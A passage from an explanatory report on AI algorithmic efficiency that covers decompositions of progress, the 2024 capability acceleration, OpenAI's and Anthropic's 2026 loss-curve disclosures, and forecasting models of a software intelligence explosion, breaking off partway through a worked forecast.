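| Roodman and Bye, since 2023 | Lowest price per question | Benchmark score | 13-fold |
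| Zhu, 2025–2026 | Posted prices across the market | Estimated quality | 2.1-fold |

The training estimates matter most for an overhang. A 13-fold fall in price may only mean that a small model can now do what once took a large one, so it does not mean that a developer could train a model 13 times as efficiently. Lower running costs can still raise capability if the developer uses the savings to let a model reason for longer.

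### Byrnes's decomposition

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that widely quoted rates of algorithmic progress mix several kinds of improvement, most of which cannot keep growing exponentially. Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has become at most ten times more efficient since 2018, allowing a factor of 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and 2 for newer methods such as the Muon optimizer.

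| Kind of improvement | Examples | Gain since 2018 | Gain in the nanochat example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, optimizers | Up to about 10 | 5 |
| Handling long texts | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but no estimate | – |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster attention software, lower precision | Perhaps 20 over a careless first version | 2.5 |
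| Data | Expert-written text, filtering, distillation | No estimate | 8 |
| New kinds of training | Human feedback, reasoning | Not measured as efficiency | – |
| Cheaper hardware | More operations per dollar | Not algorithmic | 6 |

The last column gives Byrnes's rough explanation of one well-documented case. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's open project nanochat produced a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. The cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Excluding hardware savings, the gain is 100-fold, and Byrnes attributes only a factor of 5, or 26% a year, to the core learning algorithm.

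Byrnes chose plausible values for these factors rather than measuring them. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment is a partial check. Its gains of 3.7 from the model recipe and 12 from the text are close to Byrnes's 5 and 8, but its combined gain was only 15, compared with 40 from multiplying Byrnes's two factors. If the gains overlapped as much in nanochat, tuning for hardware would have to account for a factor of 6 or 7 instead of 2.5.

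Tuning for hardware takes constant work, but its gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. It can also lead to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the chips have to wait for each other. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although an outsider would see only more chips, used as well as before.

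Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflated an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put efficiency gains at about fourfold a year in 2025. Seven years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 16,000. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the whole period. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in earlier years, when easy improvements were more plentiful. Others think the growing number of researchers could have sped up progress.

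### Replies to the decomposition

One critic used published figures to challenge an earlier version of Byrnes's estimate of the gains from hardware tuning. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2022–2025, so better use of chips had improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Byrnes accepted the figures and rewrote that part. The figures support the view that hardware tuning mostly maintains chip use as clusters grow.

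The critic also argued that the decomposition underestimates the contribution of algorithms, because the ablation study it relies on tested only six changes. DeepSeek and Kimi models use many others, including finer-grained mixtures of experts, new forms of attention and better optimizers. Hans Gundlach, the study's lead author, replied that it covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that several later inventions are probably important. Byrnes responded by raising the estimate for core learning from 3–5 to 10.

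As evidence of larger gains, the critic pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. None of them used distillation or synthetic data. But Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the difference. The older model's greater efficiency also shows how much developers can differ at any one time, which was Whitfill's objection.

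Another objection is that Byrnes's estimate leaves out reasoning. A small model trained to reason can beat a much larger one that was not, so training a model to reason is an efficiency gain in the ordinary sense. Byrnes agrees that reasoning matters, but excludes it because the exponential rates in dispute were about other things. This choice greatly affects the estimate. Ho's tenfold a year includes reasoning and data, whereas Byrnes's 30% a year excludes both, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look.

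The commenters also disagreed about distillation. One said it gave small models a one-time boost, after which they could improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that better large models make better teachers. A 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a new model might match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an old one, so the model size needed for a given ability keeps falling. Both can be right, since that size can fall while the gap between small and large models stays constant.

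Byrnes argues that if ten years of work on transformers produced little beyond the first idea, then researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach allows. A large gain from refining transformers would therefore be unlikely. Byrnes still expects a sudden jump, but from a different kind of AI.

### The acceleration of 2024

Amodei has written that AI companies regularly find efficiency improvements of about 1.2-fold or 2-fold, and occasionally one of about 10-fold. He puts efficiency progress at fourfold a year, so a tenfold gain equals 20 months of progress. If such gains immediately improved the best available models, they might be visible in test scores.

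Epoch AI tracks those scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a regularly updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale. It found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which it reports as a 90% acceleration. The uncertainty range for the new rate is 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one, and the change could have happened at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth acceleration would fit the data as well. On a separate measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

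A bend in one such line would be weak evidence of acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it produced a false positive 38% of the time on average. Later work has strengthened the case. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later scores. On three of four measures, the best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

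The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools, and has little data from before reasoning models. The other three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

The estimated date of April 2024 is puzzling because it is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The method may be responsible, since it required the two lines to meet and so could show a bend but not a jump. In an update from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the lines separately and found slopes of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it. The reasoning line was 4.7 points higher on the day of OpenAI's release, and the two lines cross in about February 2024 if extended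 backwards. A jump in September 2024 would therefore look like a bend several months earlier if the lines were required to meet.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with 130.0 points in June 2024. Twelve weeks later o1-mini scored 136.6, and in December the full o1 scored 142.7. This gain of 12.7 points in six months equals about two years of progress on the trend line for models without reasoning, or a year and a half at the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI had found with older data. That is close to a step-change, though it came in two releases. The index also has no natural unit, so a point at 140 may not represent the same improvement as a point at 130.

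### One break at each company

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends each had one break, at different dates. If so, the combined trend mixes two separate changes. The different dates suggest that each company adopted a new method when it was ready, because new chips or a change in the benchmarks should have affected both companies at about the same time.

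Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models fit this well. OpenAI's best score rose only 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, then almost 8 with o1-mini in September. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came five months later and scored 7.5 points higher than the company's previous best.

A single break is harder to identify for Anthropic. Its models gained 7.8 points without reasoning in the eight months to October 2024, nearly as fast as the later trend for reasoning models. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they gained less than 3 points in five months, then 18 in the ten months from August 2025. A line fitted to these scores could bend in early 2024, early 2025 or late 2025, so reasoning was probably not the only cause of faster progress.

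### Whether reasoning released an overhang

DeepSeek provides the clearest test, because it built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. The Rosetta Stone estimates of k suggest that V3 would have needed about 5 times the training compute to gain those 6.6 points, with a range of 4 to 10 times depending on the model family used. An existing model could thus gain a large part of the ability through further training.

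This is an overhang in the sense that the abilities were already latent in trained models. It also spread quickly, as one would expect of an overhang. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's, and none of them had to wait for a larger data centre.

But R1 did not get this ability at constant compute. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and Epoch AI agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use that length well. The extra compute is used for every answer rather than in training, which makes each answer more expensive. That added expense may not last, given how fast the price of reaching a given score has fallen, but the first users of each new ability paid it.

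The lasting change in slope is also hard to explain as the release of a fixed overhang, which should have made scores jump and then rise at the old rate. Instead they kept rising about twice as fast for nearly two years. Companies were using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning over the same period, so they seem to have found a new way to turn compute into capability. The initial jump of 5 to 7 points, worth roughly a year of earlier progress, is the part that best fits a released overhang.

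Reasoning is therefore a precedent for a gain that arrives within months and that trends in training compute would not have predicted. It is much weaker evidence that transformers waste their parameters, because the method left the architecture almost unchanged and made models use more computation per answer.

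## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about efficiency in 2026

Historical estimates are so uncertain partly because AI companies rarely publish their training compute or their losses. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released some of these figures during a debate about how to limit the pace of AI development.

### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Base models have finished pretraining but have had no further training. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of the training data.

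A log-perplexity of 0.99 is equivalent to guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to guessing among 2.1. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 was much higher, but ordinary text is harder to predict than code.

The table's figures come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and the abilities reported for each level come from *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网.

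| Log-perplexity | Models | Abilities that Pachocki ties to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | – |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | – |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | GPT-6.2 Astra's level | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Further transformative abilities expected |

An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see an "avalanche" of advances like the recent one in mathematics as soon as 2027.

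### How a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 0.15 lower than GPT-4's. Loss is an average of logarithms, so small differences compound over the length of a text. If a model's loss falls by 0.15 per token, the probability it gives to the correct version of a 100-token passage rises about three million times.

The average also doesn't show which tokens improved. Most tokens in a program are brackets, repeated names and other text that weak models already predict well. Suppose that one token in fifty is a hard step, that a task contains fifty hard steps, and that a mistake on any of them makes the task fail. Raising the probability of getting each hard step right from 0.9 to 0.98 then raises the task's success rate from 0.5% to 36%. The loss on the hard tokens falls from 0.105 to 0.020, but the average loss falls by only 0.0017 because hard tokens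 are rare.

Each further reduction also takes more compute as the loss approaches its floor. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the gap between the loss and this floor takes about 49 times the compute. That would lower Chinchilla's loss by 4%, from 1.97 to 1.90.

Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression. On this view, a model that predicts unseen text better has learned more of the text's underlying structure, so small reductions in loss can change its behaviour a great deal.

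None of this predicts which abilities will appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that nobody had foreseen where on the scale each ability would fall. Pachocki extrapolated his expectation for 0.68–0.70 from a few models at one company.

### Gains that the loss does not register

A model can also become much more capable without any change in its base model's loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but very different capability scores. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

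| OpenAI model | Base-model loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how common such gains are, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss and fitted a formula that predicts the capability score from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than a lower base-model loss. The proportion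 may differ at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A sevenfold acceleration

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two joined straight lines to the curve's losses by release date. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, the analysis puts the acceleration at roughly 4- to 10-fold.

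At the new rate, a fall that used to take five years takes nine months. By that measure, OpenAI's pretraining has gone through a step-change, but its capability scores have not sped up nearly as much.

In 2024, by contrast, capability scores began rising nearly twice as fast, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI's base models hardly improved. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, released in March 2023. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and overestimated the later one.

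### Possible causes of the fall

Changes in OpenAI's models or in the measurement could have produced the steeper line. Different tests would reveal each cause:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Plot the loss against training compute instead of date |
| Better algorithms | Train the old and new designs on the same text with equal compute |
| Better data | Train one design on the old and new text |
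| Training text closer to the test code | Measure the loss on other kinds of text |
| A new tokenizer | Measure the loss per character instead of per token |

Raschka (2026) asks for the first of these plots in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to make it.

Public information already suggests that training runs grew. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and finally used the computing capacity that had built up. In March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model code-named Spud as two years of research coming together. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large run, which outsiders estimate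 takes three or four months.

gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming to know that it is true. If it is right, OpenAI did release an overhang, but one that came from its own delay. The improvement looked sudden because a company had fallen behind what known methods allowed, and no single new idea was needed. GPT-4.5 offers some support. OpenAI had already reached a loss of 0.876 with that larger model in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same in 2026, so the first part of the fall only took OpenAI back to where it had been.

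A change of tokenizer is a less likely cause of the fall in loss. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens. If 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 become 900 tokens, the average rises to 1.00 even though the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some progress in 2024, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was, but it could not have caused a fall in 2026.

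The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One reason is that the test text is OpenAI's codebase, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they might predict this text much better while improving less on everything else. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, later ones might also be better at predicting it for that reason.

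Ivanov found that losses on web pages, code and other text correlated strongly across the open models, and that the choice of text made little difference to the main result. This is a partial answer, because a strong correlation doesn't rule out an unusually large gain on code at one company, and Ivanov could not test OpenAI's base models. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that an artefact explains the curve but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Much of the random error should cancel out in comparisons between models, because they are all tested on the same sample, but any bias towards code would remain even with a larger sample of the same code.

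Even a perfectly measured fall in loss would be hard to convert into a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the lowest achievable loss on this text. Suppose the loss above that floor falls with compute at the rate in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Going from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would then take about 13 times the compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 120 times if it is 0.65. Either figure would include the effect of larger training runs as well as better methods.

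### Anthropic's loss curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The post includes Anthropic's own curve:

| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
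|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
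| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies use different test data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Comparing the AECI scores also takes some care, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public one.

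Anthropic's acceleration is much milder. Its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, up to the November internal model. Without the internal models, the fall since April is only 0.013, and any acceleration is small.

OpenAI's loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. OpenAI made most of its improvement in 2026, whereas Anthropic had made most of its by April. The comparison is rough because the floors may differ, but it fits gw's idea that OpenAI was catching up. It does not suggest that OpenAI found something in 2026 that put its pretraining far ahead.

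Kaplan also warns that a developer can change the measured loss without changing the quality of the finished model. The loss depends partly on how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, on extra training objectives, and on differences in format between the training and test text. If any of these changed between two models, the effect on the loss would look like progress or a lack of it.

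### Under 10²⁶ operations

On the same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders usually overestimate the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for more. He also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures.

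Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Even a developer that didn't limit its own research might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations for any one model.

The word "most" allows exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the undisclosed compute used for AI models, replies that the statement is consistent with larger budgets for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Those models include the strongest released ones in Anthropic's table. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that new methods available later in 2026 cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third. If so, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations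 to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2.

A count of operations is also a poor guide to hardware use unless their precision is known. Nesov had guessed that earlier Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations at 8-bit precision. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov suggested a run with about a quarter as many operations, but at 16 bits, where each takes roughly twice as much chip time. The hardware estimate therefore fell only by about half.

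Anthropic's statement still matters for the historical estimates, which attribute to algorithmic progress whatever improvement compute does not explain. If researchers overestimated how much Anthropic's compute had grown, they underestimated how much its efficiency had improved. If the overestimate of compute grew to a factor of 4 over three years, the true annual efficiency multiplier would be about 1.6 times the estimated one. If they had overestimated compute by the same factor for every model, the estimated rate of efficiency improvement would not change.

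The disclosure is good evidence that some highly capable models took less training compute than outsiders believed. Anthropic did not publish the compute used for each model, so the rate of improvement can't be calculated from it. The disclosure also does not show that the most capable models achieved their gains without using more training compute.

### Research compute and training compute

Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The apparent contradiction comes from conflating training compute, which is used to train a particular model, with research compute, which is used for experiments to work out how to train it. Companies also use a lot of compute to produce synthetic training data.

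A hundred trial runs of 10²⁴ operations each add up to 10²⁶, as much as a large final run. If the trials reveal a way to make that final run three times as efficient, an observer who counts only the final run sees a threefold algorithmic gain but misses half the compute the company used. A rival that learned the method could skip the trials, so an idea can spread suddenly even when finding it took a lot of time and compute.

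Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three measures, one of which is how they allocate compute. Several years of these figures would help show whether efficiency gains come from better ideas or from a growing budget for experiments.

The question matters for explaining Anthropic's recent progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI is speeding up research at the company. According to 虎嗅网, METR estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times their historical rate, but leaves several explanations open. The assessment says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways,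 and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

One interpretation is that AI systems now do enough research to speed up their own development. OpenAI offers some evidence that its agents are helping more. They independently completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also credits its programming agent, Codex, with contributing to insights about pretraining. But the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in about February, before the agents' completion rate rose.

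The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues instead that research compute explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic. How much depends on how strongly progress responds to extra experiments. If the rate of progress rises in proportion to research compute, 1.9 times the compute is enough to explain the acceleration. If it rises only with the square root, because researchers run the most promising experiments first, the company needs 3.6 times as much. With compute growing fourfold a year, that increase takes about eleven months. But research compute was also growing before the acceleration. If new ideas get harder to find, steady growth in compute may only keep progress steady, and an acceleration would require compute to grow faster than before.

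The timing of Anthropic's models could explain another part of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit well with a jump when the larger Mythos models were introduced, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration is the speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier. All of these could have contributed, and the public data are too sparse to show how much each did.

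### Why the figures do not identify architecture

Pretraining loss depends on a model's size, training text, optimizer and architecture. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a comparison in which only the architecture changed. Reinforcement learning accounts for many of the gains in ability that pretraining loss doesn't measure, and it can produce them without changing the architecture.

The closest public evidence is the small-scale experiment on training recipes described earlier. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that better text contributed more than three times as much as better model recipes, but they doubt that the same split holds for frontier models.

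The openly tested redesigns are too weak to explain much of the change in OpenAI's curve. Looping and Engram together might give a factor of 1.3 at equal compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 10% of a 13-fold gain and 5% of a 120-fold gain, the two illustrative values for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have better designs that it has not published, and Astra may be a looped model, as rumoured.

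Even the number of separate improvements is uncertain. Nesov thinks both companies keep training existing base models and rerelease them under new names. If so, several points on a curve could come from one pretraining run, and a single large advance could look like a steady series of smaller ones. To measure what architecture contributed, OpenAI or Anthropic could train its 2023 design with its 2026 text, optimizer and compute, then compare the result with its current base model.

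## How a forecast should weigh a possible jump

Until a company publishes such a comparison, forecasters have to judge how likely a large efficiency gain is without advance evidence of one. Most of their models don't account for that possibility separately.

### How forecasting models treat efficiency

The simplest approach gives efficiency a fixed yearly multiplier. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write a leading developer's effective compute after t years as

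C₀ × (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t

where C₀ is the starting level and the other terms are yearly growth factors: g_i for investment in training compute, g_a for algorithms and data, and g_h for hardware per dollar. Efficiency then grows by the factor g_a every year, whatever anyone discovers in the meantime.

In a second approach, the benefit of better algorithms depends on compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast the usual formula, C = A × T, with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. Here C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 1,000 and T is 10, the second formula gives a capability of 100. In this case, better algorithms add nothing because there is too little compute to use the existing ones, but doubling the compute quadruples capability.

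The third approach adds feedback from AI research. According to a review in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divide research into many tasks. As AI automates more of them, research inputs grow and efficiency improves faster. In the project's own model, AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human researchers. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the final stage, while in others progress stalls until more compute is available.

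In all of these models, efficiency changes smoothly, even when it accelerates, but the total gain can still be enormous. In most simulations from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035, an average of about 2.2- to 6-fold a year over nine years.

Forecasters also adjust their models' results by hand. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, moved a median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Allowing for the chance of a sudden efficiency gain would move the median earlier.

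### r and the software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI that improves its own software could keep accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The answer depends heavily on a number called r, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates as

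r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The ratio r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of inputs. If both triple every year, r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while inputs triple, r = ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

The threshold for an explosion is 1. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do about twice as much research. A doubling of research inputs then produces r further doublings of efficiency, so the process speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and twice the research effort makes discoveries come twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

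| r | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | About 510 years |
| 1 | Always six months | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 20 months |

These times leave out two obstacles that Eth and Davidson consider. Researchers may need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms, and every new system takes time to train.

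### Whether scale-dependent gains inflate r

Training compute grew enormously in the past, which kept making scale-dependent algorithms more valuable after their discovery. Compute would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion, so an estimate of r based on the historical record may be too high.

Over long periods the effect is large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two figures from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of past progress. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold by 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Holding compute constant raises the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, which would roughly halve r. Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the transformer.

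Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the bias is small in the figures that AI companies use, because they probably measure progress every few months. An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it trains a better one, with new algorithms, on 3 × 10²⁵.
2. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The usual calculation gives a gain of 10²⁶/(3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.
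3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company trains the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ operations.
4. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, so the corrected gain is 2.5.

The correction can change the forecast when r is near the threshold, even though it looks modest. If research inputs tripled over the same year, the correction would lower r from 1.10 to 0.83, changing the forecast from an explosion to a fizzle. With a measured gain of 10, a correction of the same proportion would leave r at about 1.6, still above the threshold.

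The corrected test also leaves out how compute helps researchers find better algorithms. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements are easier to notice in larger experiments, where they have a bigger advantage over a well-tuned older design. The 2026 algorithms in the example might be worth 2.5 at the old scale, but researchers might never have found them by running experiments at that scale.

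Scale dependence could also raise a forecast. If each level of compute opens up a different pool of possible improvements, past levels are a poor guide to the next pool, which could be richer. Forethought therefore thinks the finding can move an estimate either way, because it weakens both the case that past rates would continue at constant compute and the case that nothing faster is possible.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

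Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three factors and multiply them:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

The first factor is the same ratio as r. They set it to 1, assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index (ECI), estimate that it rises 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by a fraction x of more than about 0.15, or 15%.

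Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive in 2026. If that is right, and AI gave researchers almost no help in February 2025, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to research was not yet large enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

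The threshold moves a great deal with the estimate of efficiency growth. Here research inputs triple each year in every row:

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 0.37 | About 40% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Value used by Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
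| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess for all kinds of training | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, the observed 9% would already be enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote, considers some estimates in earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion too conservative. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

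The factor of 6.5 is uncertain too, because it comes from a line fitted across many models. Comparisons within model families suggest about 4 points, which would raise the 15% threshold to about 24%. The available data are therefore consistent with values on both sides of the threshold.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster can add the possibility of a jump to a smooth forecast without settling the value of r. The example below covers the total gain in training efficiency over three years.

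1. **Smooth baseline.** Efficiency triples each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2- and 4.5-fold. After three years the median gain is 27-fold and the 80% range is 8- to 91-fold.
2. **Chance of a jump.** The period from 2012 to 2026 contains one clear case, the transformer. Reasoning models are a possible second, though they also use more compute per answer. Adding half a case, a standard correction for small counts, gives 1.5/14 or 2.5/14, so the yearly chance is about 11% or 18%.
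3. **Size.** The gain on first full-scale use is 3-fold with 50% probability, 10-fold with 35% and 100-fold with 15%. These weights are a judgement. The transformer was worth less than tenfold in the smallest tests and nearly a hundredfold at 2017 budgets, and a comparable change could arrive anywhere in that range or a little below it.
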